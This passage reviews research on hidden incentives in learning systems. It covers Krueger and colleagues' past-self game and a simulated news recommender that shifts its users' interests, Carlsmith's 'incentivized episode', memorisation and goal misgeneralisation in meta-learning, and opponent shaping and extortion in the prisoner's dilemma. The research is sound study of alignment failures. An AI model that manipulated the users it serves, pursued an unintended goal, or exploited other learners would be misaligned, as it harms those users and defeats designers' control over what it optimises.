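If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, the average reward would be −1/2 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, and the learner would defect. But during a run of cooperation, the learner collects most of its rewards for cooperating in the better row, and during a run of defection, it collects most of its rewards for defecting in the worse row. This brings the two estimates closer together. When defection starts to look better, the learner defects several consecutive times, its rewards fall to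 −1/2, and cooperation looks better again.

In the cooperative runs, both estimates stayed near −0.07, which fits the observed behaviour. Under the reward table, an average of −0.07 for each action means that 7% of cooperative moves and 57% of defections followed a defection. Since the learner must switch from cooperation to defection as often as it switches back, it has to cooperate about 86% of the time.

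### How much to blame on meta-learning

The Q-learning result shows that a myopic learner can come to act for later reward without meta-learning, which is easy to overlook. In the comments on *Non-myopia stories*, a post that lists six ways an AI system might come to care about what happens after its training episode, the author wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had shown such behaviour without meta-learning. A commenter pointed to the Q-learner, and the post now carries a correction.

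Still, the Q-learning result is more fragile than it appears from the three runs out of five. In a set of 30 runs that included those five, ten learners mostly cooperated and the rest learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues had given each of the 30 learners a made-up memory of having defected after a defection, for a reward of −1/2, and set its previous move to cooperate. Without this kind of start, every learner defected. Once cooperation was established, it lasted through runs of 50,000 steps, though the researchers had no proof that it would last forever.

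Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) provide some theory for this case in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, which studies learners like this one in environments where rewards depend on the learner's policy as well as its action. Their main example is Newcomb's problem. A player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it expected the player to take just that box. Taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more than taking the closed box alone, but players who would take both find the closed box empty.

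The game against one's past self has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Bell and colleagues simplify that problem to four rewards. Adding 1 to each number in the table above and then multiplying by 10 gives the same four rewards. The learner's past takes the place of the predictor. As long as the learner's policy is steady, its previous move indicates that policy as well as a prediction would.

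According to one of their theorems, if a learner's value estimates become accurate and it in the end takes only the action it rates highest, it can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is the best one available, given that the learner follows that policy. In the past-self game, a learner that cooperates with probability $p$ earns $p-1$ on average by cooperating and $p-\tfrac12$ by defecting. Defecting earns 1/2 more whatever $p$ is, so constant defection is the only ratifiable policy.

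This doesn't contradict the experiment, because the cooperative Q-learners never settled. They kept exploring at a constant rate and switching between the two actions. The theorem also requires that the learner keep trying every action. If it stops trying defection, its estimate for defection may stay wrong, and Bell and colleagues show that the theory then no longer rules out a constant policy of cooperation.

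The outer loop was the only difference between the REINFORCE learners that passed and those that failed, so the cooperation of those that failed can reasonably be attributed to it. But removing the outer loop and setting the discount factor to zero isn't enough to make a learner myopic, because the way the algorithm assigns credit also matters. REINFORCE with a zero discount factor compares the two moves available at the present step, while this form of Q-learning compares averages over different stretches of the learner's past.

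### A predictor that accepted a worse prediction

Krueger and colleagues built a similar test for supervised learning, which has no actions or rewards. At each step, the learner predicts two random numbers, $y_1$ and $y_2$. Both are zero on average, so predicting zero for each gives the smallest expected error. The variance of $y_2$ is always 1, while $y_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$ in one hidden state and is exactly zero in the other. If the learner's prediction for $y_2$ is above 0.5, the next step is in the state where $y_1$ is zero.

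With squared error as the loss, moving the second prediction from 0 to just over 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected loss at this step and removes $\sigma^2$ from the expected loss at the next. If $\sigma^2$ is greater than 0.25, a learner that took both steps into account would gain by making the worse prediction.

Ordinary gradient descent again passed the test, with predictions close to zero. Under population-based training, learners often ended with a second prediction above 0.5, particularly in large populations with short intervals. The second target is noisy, so some predictions presumably drift above 0.5 by chance. The first target then becomes easier for those learners to predict, so the outer loop copies them. No learner needed to represent the hidden state or work out how its prediction affected that state.

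### The simulated news site

Both tests are very abstract, so Krueger and colleagues also simulated the news site, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, one user arrives, the recommender chooses an article for the top position, and the user clicks on something. The user type $x$ has a loyalty $g_x$, which determines how often such users visit, and an interest $W_{x,y}$ in each article type $y$. If $\hat y$ is the type of the top article, then

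$$g_x \leftarrow g_x+\alpha_1 W_{x,\hat y},\qquad W_{x,\hat y}\leftarrow W_{x,\hat y}+\alpha_2$$

after which the simulation rescales the interests so that their overall size stays the same. Users who like the top article visit more often, and seeing an article on a topic increases interest in that topic. The rate for loyalty, $\alpha_1$, was 0.03, ten times the rate for interests, $\alpha_2$.

The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 of these networks at a time, each with its own copy of the site. They ran 20 trials without the outer loop and 20 with it, and matched the random starting conditions. In the trials with the outer loop, it compared the networks' accuracy every ten steps and copied the best over the worst. It didn't change any settings, so it could influence the networks only by copying them.

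With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster and ended higher. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Users change in this simulation whatever the recommender does, and after a few hundred steps a single type of user usually made up nearly the whole audience. The experiment therefore measured only how much the outer loop added to this change.

A more accurate recommender might change its users more simply because it is more accurate, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders with and without the outer loop at equal accuracy. Those with the outer loop changed their users less than the others did when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above 60%. They concluded that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive that the outer loop reveals.

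That is a reasonable reading, but a recommender's high accuracy may partly result from the shift in its audience, because users are easier to predict once they are all of one type. The comparison would be more convincing if it also measured how well each recommender predicted a fixed audience. The result also depended on the simulation's settings, and held as long as the site began with a roughly even mix of users and loyalty changed faster than interests.

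### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy called context swapping, or "environment swapping" in the workshop version. They run one copy of the environment for each learner and move each learner to another copy after every step. If there are more learners than steps in an interval, no learner returns to the same copy before the outer loop acts.

In the game, cooperating still lowers a learner's reward by 1/2, but the benefit of 1 goes to the next learner to arrive in that environment. Since population-based training ranks learners against each other, cooperating now lowers a learner's own score and raises another learner's. This removes the advantage that had allowed cooperation to spread.

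Swapping reduced cooperation in the game and high predictions in the supervised test almost to their levels without an outer loop. The main exception was small populations with short intervals. Ten learners with an interval of 1 still cooperated as much as 20% of the time. Swapping also eliminated runs in which the Q-learners cooperated most of the time.

On the simulated news site, swapping had no clear effect on how fast or how far users changed under population-based training, and it mainly made learning harder for recommenders without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues think the method was unsuitable there because each copy of the site develops its own audience over time, so a recommender that suits one copy may do badly on the next. The method also assumes that the copies don't influence each other. A real news site would have to divide its readers into separate groups, but readers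 in different groups could still talk to each other.

### Two meanings of "episode"

Around the time of the workshop version, Hubinger (2019) suggested a similar experiment in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*. He would give an agent a way to increase its reward in the next episode, measure whether the agent used it, and then repeat the measurement with different kinds of population-based training. He has also shared code for replicating parts of the past-self game.

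A commenter on Hubinger's post described an extreme case, in which a training scheme randomises all of an agent's weights whenever the agent fails an episode and otherwise leaves them unchanged. The scheme scores each episode separately, but given unlimited time it should end with an agent that also ensures its success in future episodes, because any other agent would eventually fail and lose its weights. Scoring episodes separately therefore doesn't stop a selection process from favouring agents that influence later episodes.

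Carlsmith (2023) introduced terms for this problem in *Two concepts of an "episode"*. The *intuitive episode* is the natural unit that the designers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The *incentivized episode* is the period over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from January to July, that period can't be longer than six months, but it may be far shorter.

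Designers usually choose a unit that ends with a reward and a reset, so the two often coincide. Carlsmith gives an example of how they can differ. A thousand agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, learning as they go, and the designers keep the agent that does best in the last game. The designers may think of each game as an episode, but an agent that could sacrifice an early game to do better in the last one would have an advantage.

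In the past-self game, the intuitive episode is a single step, and so is the incentivized episode under REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero. Population-based training lengthens the incentivized episode, even with an interval of 1, because each learner's reward when the learners are compared depends partly on its move one step earlier. A designer therefore can't infer the incentivized episode's length from the interval or the discount factor. Carlsmith recommends examining the details of the training process and running experiments, since the Q-learning result shows how easy it is to miss something.

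Carlsmith expects outer loops to exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent in many cases. *Non-myopia stories* also notes that researchers form a kind of outer loop when they try several algorithms and keep the one that works best, but they choose among few candidates. Carlsmith thinks this pressure is usually weak enough to ignore, while *Non-myopia stories* leaves the question open and suggests an experiment.

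A short incentivized episode doesn't guarantee a short-sighted model, either. An agent that earns reward for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes might learn the goal of collecting as many coins as possible over all time. Training would not have pushed it to care about coins after the ten minutes, but might not have discouraged it from caring about them. Carlsmith admits that the incentivized episode is hard to define precisely, and one reader objected that the concept is confused and invalidates some of his conclusions about long-term goals.

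### Limits of the toy environments

Krueger and colleagues designed the two small tests to elicit the behaviour, so the results are weak evidence of how often it would occur in a system with many competing incentives, where the behaviour that earns more reward might take thousands of coordinated actions. The strongest effects also needed large populations, and training hundreds of copies of a large model would take far more compute than training hundreds of single numbers.

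A learner that consists of one probability can't plan or represent the future. It acts for later reward only in the sense that selection has favoured a habit with later benefits. Commenters on *Non-myopia stories* disagreed about whether more capable learners would be different. One argued that an outer loop produces agents that repeat whatever worked in training. Another replied that agents that plan ahead would outperform those and so be more likely to survive. The experiments don't settle this, because none of their learners could plan.

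The news site is more realistic, but Krueger and colleagues call it "an extremely crude representation of reality". Real readers get news from elsewhere, and their interests don't grow by a fixed amount each time they see an article.

The tests are also difficult to apply to an already trained model. In *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs*, one of the team proposed playing the past-self game with large language models to check whether they ignore the effects of their answers on later inputs. But the game was designed to test learning algorithms, and a trained model first has to be told its goal. If it then cooperates with its future self, it may only be imitating people in its training text who plan ahead. A commenter suggested testing models on material too unfamiliar for simple imitation, perhaps in an invented language.

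## 2019 to 2023: agents that scored well without learning what was intended

The myopic learners in the past-self game picked up an incentive that their designers had meant to hide. Between 2019 and 2023, several research teams trained agents to adapt to new tasks and had the opposite problem. The agents earned reasonable scores, but closer tests showed that they had learned something simpler than intended.

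Ortega and colleagues' theory that meta-training leads to Bayesian behaviour holds only if the outer loop finds the best possible weights, and only for tasks from the training distribution. Both limits mattered in practice.

### Memorising the training tasks

A meta-learner should use the data from a new task to work out what to do. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Meta-Learning without Memorization* that it can solve the training tasks without this data if a single function gives the right answers in all of them.

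In the main example, each task concerned one object. The learner saw greyscale images of the object on a table and had to estimate how far it had turned from its reference position. For an unfamiliar object, the learner could infer the reference position only from the labelled examples that came with the task. But there were just 50 training objects, so a network could learn to recognise each one, store its reference position in the weights and ignore the examples.

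On 15 new objects, MAML had a mean squared error of 5.39. A conditional neural process, which compresses the examples into a summary and feeds it to a second network, had an error of 8.48. That was worse than the 7.33 of an ordinary network trained on all the objects together and then trained further on each new one. Networks that memorised also had lower training errors than networks that adapted, so an engineer who chose by training error would have picked one that memorised.

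Yin and colleagues call tasks *mutually exclusive* if no single model can solve all of them at once. Image-recognition researchers usually ensure this by renumbering the classes for every task, so the same handwritten character may be class 3 in one task and class 11 in the next. When Yin and colleagues gave each character a permanent number instead, MAML's accuracy on new characters was 7.8%, compared with 5% for guessing, in tests with 20 classes and one example of each.

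They define complete memorisation as

$$I(\hat y;\mathcal D \mid x,\theta)=0$$

where $\hat y$ is the learner's prediction, $\mathcal D$ the data from the current task, $x$ the input and $\theta$ the meta-parameters. $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Here it is zero, so once the input and the meta-parameters are fixed, the task's data has no effect on the prediction. This does harm only if the correct answer depends on that data.

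Their remedy relies on a difference between the two solutions. A memorising network has to hold the answers for all the training tasks in its weights, while an adapting network can get them from the examples. They therefore added a charge for information in the weights:

$$\text{prediction error}+\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,r(\theta)\big)$$

Each weight is drawn at random from a distribution with a learned mean and spread, and these distributions together make up $q$. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $q$ is from a standard normal distribution, $r$. Storing a precise fact requires precise weights, which moves $q$ away from $r$ and increases the penalty. The penalty applies only to weights that aren't used to adapt to the task, so the network can still do whatever complex processing of the examples it needs.

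With this penalty, MAML's error on new objects fell to 2.26 and its accuracy on the handwritten characters rose to 83.3%. The conditional neural process's error on new objects fell to 2.89, while a standard penalty on the size of all the weights reduced it only to 6.86. The penalty's strength, $\beta$, needs tuning, because a network memorises if $\beta$ is too low and can't store enough to do the task if it is too high.

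Extra information can also cause memorisation. In another test, both methods easily learned to predict points on a wave of unknown height from a few examples. When they also received a label that identified the height, they relied on the label and failed on test tasks where it was random.

### Memorisation in reinforcement learning

All of these experiments used supervised learning, but Yin and colleagues expect the same problem with robots that have to adapt to different environments. Suppose a robot chef trains in 50 kitchens, each with its own pattern of tiles. The robot can memorise which cupboard holds the pot for each pattern and walk straight to it in the first episode, which earns the best possible score. It would not search a new kitchen, because it never learned to look around. A supervised learner is given examples of the new task, even if it ignores them, but this robot would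 have to explore to collect the information it needs.

The condition on the tasks also carries over. Let $J_k(\pi)$ be the expected return on task $k$ of a policy that sees only the current state, and $P(k)$ the probability of that task. Adaptation can raise the score only if

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_k P(k)\,J_k(\pi)\;<\;\sum_k P(k)\,\max_{\pi}J_k(\pi)$$

The left side is the average return of the best single policy, and the right side is the average return with a separate specialist for each task. In the earlier example with a known and an unknown option, these are 0.60 and 0.76 per episode, so adaptation can add at most 0.16. If every training task has a lamp that lights up when the unknown option is good, a single policy that follows the lamp gets 0.76. Both sides are then equal, and the learner gains nothing by trying options and remembering the results. A learner that only follows the lamp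 would have no way to determine whether the unknown option is good in a task without one.

The bandit tasks of Duan and colleagues avoid this problem because nothing in the network's initial input indicates which arm has the highest average reward. The problem is harder to rule out in a rich visual environment, where almost anything in the scene might reveal the answer.

### Alchemy

Some of the DeepMind researchers who had trained recurrent networks on the two-step task later wanted a harder test, with a hidden structure that they could still analyse exactly. Wang, King and colleagues (2021), in *Alchemy*, describe the video game they built for this. In each episode, the player finds three stones, twelve potions and a cauldron on a table. Dipping a stone in a potion may change its size, colour, shape and value, and the player earns a stone's value by dropping it into the cauldron. The rules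 of the current "chemistry" stay the same for a trial of ten episodes and then change. (The paper uses "trial" and "episode" the other way round.)

The 167,424 possible chemistries share some rules. Every stone has three hidden coordinates, each −1 or +1, so its possible states are the corners of a cube. A stone with +1 in all three is worth 15 points. Any other stone is worth the sum of its coordinates, which is −3, −1 or 1. A potion can change only one coordinate, in one direction. Red and green potions always have opposite effects, as do yellow and orange, and pink and turquoise. The chemistry determines which coordinate each pair affects, how the coordinates show in a stone's appearance, and which changes are blocked. A player who knows these rules and sees what a red potion does can work out the effect of a green one without trying it.

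Wang and colleagues trained two strong agents on millions of trials, froze their weights and tested them on 1,000 new trials. They compared the agents with three hand-written programs. The oracle was given the chemistry. The ideal observer was not given it, but tracked every chemistry consistent with its observations and planned its moves accordingly. The random heuristic dipped a stone in random potions until the stone was worth 15, then moved on to another.

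| Player | Average score per trial |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 288.5 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| VMPO agent | 156.2 |
| VMPO agent, simplified inputs | 155.4 |
| Random heuristic | 145.7 |
| IMPALA agent | 140.2 |

The ideal observer scored within about four points of the oracle, so having to find out the chemistry lowers the score very little. The better agent, VMPO, used a transformer, a type of network that can use a long record of past inputs. Its score was only about 8% of the way from the random heuristic's to the ideal observer's.

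One possible reason was that the agent had difficulty seeing and handling objects in a three-dimensional scene. To test this, Wang and colleagues made a symbolic version, in which the agent receives a list of the stones' and potions' features and only has to choose a stone and where to put it, but the score stayed the same.

The agent's random-looking dips revealed enough about the chemistry for the ideal observer to have worked it out. But the agent used as many potions in the tenth episode as in the first, while the ideal observer used fewer. Wang and colleagues also compared the agent's choices with those of two artificial players, only one of which used the fact that potions come in opposite pairs. The agent's choices better fitted the player that did not use it.

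Discounting alone does not seem to explain this. VMPO's discount factor was 0.99 per step, and an episode of the three-dimensional game takes about 450 decisions, so a reward one episode later counted for only about 1% of its value. But an episode of the symbolic version has only 20 steps, so at the same discount a reward one episode later would keep 82% of its value, and the agent did no better in that version.

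In the symbolic version, the agent scored close to the ideal observer when it received the full chemistry as an input, and much better than before when it received a list of the chemistries still possible. It could therefore use this information but had not learned to work it out for itself. The most surprising improvement came from an extra training exercise in which the agent had to report how many stones had each feature and how many potions of each colour were on the table. Although these facts were already in its input, the exercise brought its score in the symbolic version close to the ideal observer's, without any hidden information during the test. Having to predict the chemistry helped less, perhaps because that is about as hard as playing the game well.

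So the network could represent a much better strategy than the one it had learned from reward alone, as with Duan's 50-armed bandit. Wang and colleagues analysed only VMPO in depth, so the result doesn't establish that such agents generally fail at Alchemy. *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports significant improvements on the symbolic version with an agent that plans ahead as it plays.

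### When exploring costs reward first

It was unclear from the Krazy World results whether the objective caused RL² agents to stop exploring. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, examined tasks where exploring lowers reward at first but is clearly the best way to maximise total reward.

The simplest task was a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. The first arm always gave a reward of 0.5. Each of the other nine had its own average reward, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, so most were worse than the first arm but usually at least one was much better. A player who looks for that arm and then keeps pulling it can earn well over 100. In four of five training runs, RL² learned to pull only the first arm, for a total of exactly 50. It averaged 56.1 over the five runs, while Thompson sampling earned 123.3.

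When Norman and Clune reduced the first arm's reward from 0.5 to 0, RL²'s average reward rose to 117.9. Every strategy earns at least as much when the first arm gives 0.5, yet the agent earned less than half as much in that version.

The example with two options can show how this happens. The known option pays 0.6, and the unknown one pays 1 in 40% of tasks and nothing in the rest. Suppose a learner has tried the unknown option and picks the better of the two in each later episode with probability $\rho$. Its average reward in those episodes is

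$$0.4\,(0.6+0.4\rho)+0.6\,(0.6\rho)=0.24+0.52\rho$$

A perfect learner has $\rho=1$ and earns 0.76. A beginner that chooses at random has $\rho=0.5$ and earns 0.50, less than the 0.60 it would get by always taking the known option. Exploring beats the known option only if $\rho$ is above 0.88 in a trial of three episodes, 0.74 in a trial of ten, or 0.69 in an endless trial. Lengthening the trial therefore isn't enough to make exploring worthwhile for a beginner.

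Training could still succeed if the agent became good at using discoveries before it stopped exploring. But it can practise using them only after exploring, and until it improves, every bad result makes exploring less likely. Norman and Clune describe how the agent eventually stops exploring and then has nothing to learn from, so more training doesn't help.

They found the same pattern in two navigation tasks. In the first, an agent moved through a grid of 81 squares containing eight objects it could not see, each worth between −4 and 2 points. The agent loses 1 point on average the first time it steps on an object. One in three objects has a positive value, averaging 1 point, so if the agent returns only to those, each object it has discovered adds an average of $1/3$ point per later episode. Exploring therefore raises the total score if the agent can return in more than three later episodes,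 and a trial had ten episodes. Yet RL² and VariBAD hardly moved and earned about 0.2 points in total. When all the objects had values between 0 and 2, both moved around and earned 7.2 and 9.6 points, respectively.

In the other task, a maze had three visible goals, each with a 30% chance of giving +1 and otherwise giving −1. The agent had four episodes and could visit one goal in each. A first visit loses 0.4 on average but has a 30% chance of finding a goal that gives three more points on return visits, so it is worth $-0.4+0.3\times3=0.5$. If that goal gives −1, trying a second is worth $-0.4+0.3\times 2=0.2$. The best strategy therefore earns at most $0.5+0.7\times0.2=0.64$ on average. In every run, RL² and VariBAD learned to turn on the spot and earned exactly zero.

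A bonus for visiting new places didn't solve the problem. HyperX gives agents such a bonus during training and gradually removes it. Once the bonus was gone, these agents also learned to stay mostly still in the grid, even with ten times as much training.

### Separate policies for exploring and exploiting

Norman and Clune's own method, First-Explore, trains two policies that share most of one network. Within each training task, it repeats these steps:

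1. The explore policy plays an episode, with access to the record of its earlier ones.
2. The exploit policy receives the whole record and plays one episode for as much reward as it can get. This episode does not become part of the record.
3. If the exploit policy's return equals or beats the best so far in this task, the system trains it to repeat what it did.
4. If the return beats the best so far, the system also trains the explore policy to repeat the episode it played just before.

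These steps don't use the reward that the explore policy receives during its own episodes, so training can't penalise it for a search that loses reward. A poor exploit policy slows learning but doesn't train the agent to avoid exploring. After training, engineers test how many episodes of exploring give the highest total reward, and the agent explores for that many and exploits for the rest.

First-Explore earned 127.7 on the bandit, 2.0 in the grid and 0.47 in the maze. It trained for 50 hours in the grid and 75 in the maze, compared with 10 for the other methods, but those had already settled on staying still. The tasks were designed to contain the trap, so the results don't indicate how often it occurs elsewhere. The bandit comparison is the strongest evidence for the cause, since only one payout changed.

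E-RL², the earlier method of Stadie and colleagues, also ignores reward in the first episodes. But engineers have to set the number of those episodes before training, and the outer loop has to determine which of them led to a good result later. First-Explore gets a training signal after every exploring episode, from the exploit episode that follows. However, because the explore policy is trained only to improve that next exploit episode, a series of searches that are each the best at the time may explore the environment poorly overall.

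Norman and Clune also warn that the remedy could itself be dangerous. Penalties hardly affect what this kind of explore policy does, so a robot chef using one might endanger people while trying a new recipe. They suggest adding a separate safety penalty for the explore policy but have not tested this.

### The agent that followed the wrong partner

An agent may adapt to the wrong source of information even if its reward is correct and it has learned to explore competently. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that another team had trained to learn by watching others. The agent moved through a three-dimensional landscape with obstacles and coloured spheres, earning reward for visiting the spheres in the right order and losing reward for a wrong visit. The order changed each episode, and the agent had to discover it.

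During training, an expert partner often accompanied the agent and visited the spheres in the right order, then disappeared at a random point in the episode. As the team intended, the agent learned to follow the expert and remember the order after it had gone. The agent received no direct reward for following, but it was also trained to predict the expert's position, and its inputs included its own past rewards.

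In the test, the partner stayed for the whole episode and visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it and losing reward. An agent that had learned to look for the right order would have stopped following after a sphere or two, once it lost reward, and searched for the order on its own. This agent scored far worse than random movement, which would usually have earned 0 or 1. It still moved skilfully around the obstacles, whereas it got stuck when the researchers turned its view upside down.

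Shah and colleagues call such behaviour goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. They define goals by behaviour, so the term doesn't imply that the network represents following. It also differs from specification gaming, because the designers' reward was correct.

The cause resembles the memorisation that Yin and colleagues found. During training, the partner was always right, so following it worked in every task, and the agent had no need to check that rule against its rewards. The agent did adapt to each new order, but its only evidence was the partner's path. The team that trained it suggested using a wider range of partners, including unreliable ones, so that the agent would have to learn which to follow.

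Shah and colleagues tested that general approach in a simple game where an agent collected apples, avoided monsters and could pick up shields. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them, and kept collecting too many shields after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes also experienced the period without monsters, and behaved almost exactly like those trained on the full 200 steps of the test.

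Gopher, a language model, made a similar error when working from examples in its prompt, with no reinforcement learning. Ten examples showed it how to ask for the values of two unknown variables and then solve an expression, and asking first worked in all of them. When given an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher often asked what 6 was before answering.

These comparisons suggest that wider training helps, but designers have to think of the right variation in advance. The failure with the partner is better evidence than most of the others Shah and colleagues present that this can go wrong in practice, because nobody had designed the agent to fail. However, it is only one agent, and the test changed both the partner's route and how long the partner stayed.

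### Training on a very large range of tasks

*Human-timescale adaptation in an open-ended task space* (2023) describes DeepMind's AdA, the main counterexample from this period. According to Norman and Clune, AdA showed that meta-reinforcement learning can work in complex environments, and that a curriculum of suitably difficult tasks can produce agents that adapt to complicated new tasks much as people do. AdA adapts using its memory while its weights stay fixed. A very large range of tasks should make agents less likely to memorise answers, because it is harder to store one for each task.

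AdA may share the weakness that RL² showed in the bandit, though. Norman and Clune point out that, by its developers' own account, AdA always maximised the return of the current episode instead of the total over all episodes. Such an agent can still learn a lot from early episodes, as long as the actions it tries also seem likely to earn reward at the time. They suspect that AdA's success depended on tasks that didn't require giving up immediate reward to explore, but they did not test this.

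The choice and order of tasks might also help learners sacrifice immediate reward to explore. If the first tasks let a learner explore without losing reward, it can become good at using what it finds, and its $\rho$ may then be high enough when later tasks require a sacrifice. Norman and Clune propose such a curriculum for First-Explore, with tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard at each stage. They expect curricula to help other methods too.

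Engineers who want to keep training such an agent face a different difficulty. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, studied agents whose weights kept changing as the task distribution shifted. In their game, Banyan, an agent must combine and transform objects in the right order to make a goal object. The researchers could vary the map, the objects and the recipe's structure separately.

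They measured the drop in success at each shift:

$$\Delta_i=S_{\text{start}}(d_i)-S_{\text{end}}(d_{i-1})$$

Here $S_{\text{end}}(d_{i-1})$ is the success rate at the end of training on one distribution, and $S_{\text{start}}(d_i)$ is the rate at the start of the next. The rate fell sharply when the distribution changed if training had included little variety, but with great variety $\Delta_i$ was close to zero, so the agent started on the new tasks about as well as it had finished on the old ones.

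The benefit didn't build up over a sequence of ten distributions. When each distribution combined 16 maps with 16 recipe structures, success rose from about 69% at the end of the first to 94% at the end of the tenth. With 256 of each, it was 79% after the third and only 81% after the tenth. Yet the same agent's success on tasks from the first distribution rose from 77% to 93% without it seeing them again, so it ended up better at those tasks than at the ones it had just practised.

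Seth and colleagues think that the later updates kept improving the agent on what all the tasks had in common, which hindered it from learning what was particular to the current ones. Larger networks, a transformer and three methods designed for continual learning all failed to remove the plateau, which also appeared in Kinetix, a game with simulated physics. Most of these experiments had only three runs per setting, and the researchers tried the possible remedies one at a time, so a combination might still work. The study counts against the assumption that an agent trained on more varied tasks will also be easier to keep training. It doesn't contradict AdA's results, since AdA adapted with fixed weights.

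### What separated failure from success

Most of these agents had enough memory for the intended behaviour, but rewarding them for a whole trial did not guarantee that they would learn it. The clearest difference between the agents was whether a simpler strategy was the best one available in training or just easier to find.

| Case | Simpler strategy | Best possible in training? | What helped, or might help |
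|---|---|---|---|
| Object positions | Store the answer for each object | Yes | A charge for information in the weights |
| Misleading partner | Follow the partner | Yes | More varied partners (a proposal) |
| Alchemy | Use potions almost at random | No, about half the ideal score | Exercises in reporting what is on the table |
| Bandit with a sure arm | Always take the sure reward | No, less than half of what other methods earned | Separate policies, or a sure arm that pays nothing |

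If the simpler strategy is the best possible in training, a better outer loop will only find it more reliably. Engineers then have to change the tasks so that the strategy fails in some of them, or penalize it, as Yin and colleagues did. In Alchemy and the bandit, however, the intended behaviour would have scored higher on the training tasks, so the reward was already right, and a different way of reaching the same goal helped.

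An engineer can distinguish these situations by comparing the agent's score with the best possible one, but few real tasks have an ideal observer to compare with. Yin and colleagues used a simpler check, measuring MAML's accuracy on its training tasks before it had seen any of their data. High accuracy at that stage showed that it had memorised the tasks. In Alchemy, counting potions in the first and last episodes was enough to show that the agent was not using what it had learned.

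## 2018 to 2026: learners that exploit other learners

In the game against its past self, a learner's move changed the next reward it received. When the environment contains a second learner, the first learner's move can also change how the second behaves for the rest of its training. A learner that gets credit for later episodes can therefore gain by influencing what the other learns.

Ordinary algorithms ignore this possibility. A *naive learner* treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment and improves its policy against the other's present behaviour. Let $\phi_{1,m}$ and $\phi_{2,m}$ be the two players' policies in episode $m$, and $J_1$ player 1's expected return from an episode. If player 2 learns by some rule $f$, player 1's total over $M$ episodes is

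$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} J_1(\phi_{1,m},\phi_{2,m}),\qquad \phi_{2,m+1}=f(\phi_{1,m},\phi_{2,m})$$

Player 1's policy in one episode affects its return in that episode and, through $f$, the opponent's policy in later episodes. Researchers call it opponent shaping when player 1 uses this second effect to its own advantage. Opponent shaping is impossible when $M=1$, because there are no later episodes.

### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

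Most research on opponent shaping uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting is better in any single round, but over many rounds the players can respond to each other's earlier moves. A well-known strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout, but a pair that always defects is also stable, since neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

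Game theorists generally assumed that no simple strategy could force an opponent to accept an unfair share. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that such strategies "unexpectedly do exist". Their extorter needs to remember only the previous round. To earn three times as much above the mutual-defection score of 1 as its opponent does, it can use these probabilities:

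| Last round (extorter, opponent) | Payoffs $(x,y)$ | $(x-1)-3(y-1)$ | Chance that the extorter cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | −4 | $1-4/26=11/13$ |
| Cooperated, defected | 0, 5 | −13 | $1-13/26=1/2$ |
| Defected, cooperated | 5, 0 | 7 | $7/26$ |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | $0$ |

The third column explains why this works. In a long game, the extorter switches from cooperation to defection as often as it switches back, so the change in its chance of cooperating from one round to the next averages zero. In each row, this change is $1/26$ of the number in the third column, which must therefore also average zero. If $s_X$ and $s_Y$ are the average scores of the extorter and the opponent, then

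$$s_X-1=3\,(s_Y-1)$$

whatever the opponent does. An opponent who never cooperates earns 1, and so does the extorter. If the opponent cooperates at random half the time, the scores are 1.52 for the opponent and 2.56 for the extorter. If the opponent always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds, and the scores are 1.91 and 3.73. Full cooperation is the opponent's best response, although it benefits the extorter more.

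This makes naive learners vulnerable. Press and Dyson simulated opponents that changed their strategies in small steps to raise their own scores against an extorter with a factor of 5. In every run, the opponent ended up cooperating fully and scored 1.59 points to the extorter's 3.94. A player who realises that the extorter might change its strategy can refuse to cooperate and hope for a better deal, but refusal is useless if the extorter has left a fixed strategy running.

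Extorters do badly against each other. Eventually both defect in the same round, and after that neither cooperates again, so both end up earning 1 per round. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that this family of strategies is unstable in an evolving population, and that even an advantage from recognising other players would be short-lived, because opponents would evolve to counteract it.

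### Learning with the opponent's next step in view

Press and Dyson designed their extorter by algebra. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, presented at a conference in 2018, gave a learner a way to influence an opponent by gradient steps. Their method, LOLA, assumes that the opponent is about to take one naive learning step, and maximises the return after that step. With $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ for the players' policies, $V_1$ and $V_2$ for their expected returns, and $\eta$ for the opponent's step size, player 1 moves in the direction

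$$\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1+\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1\big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$$

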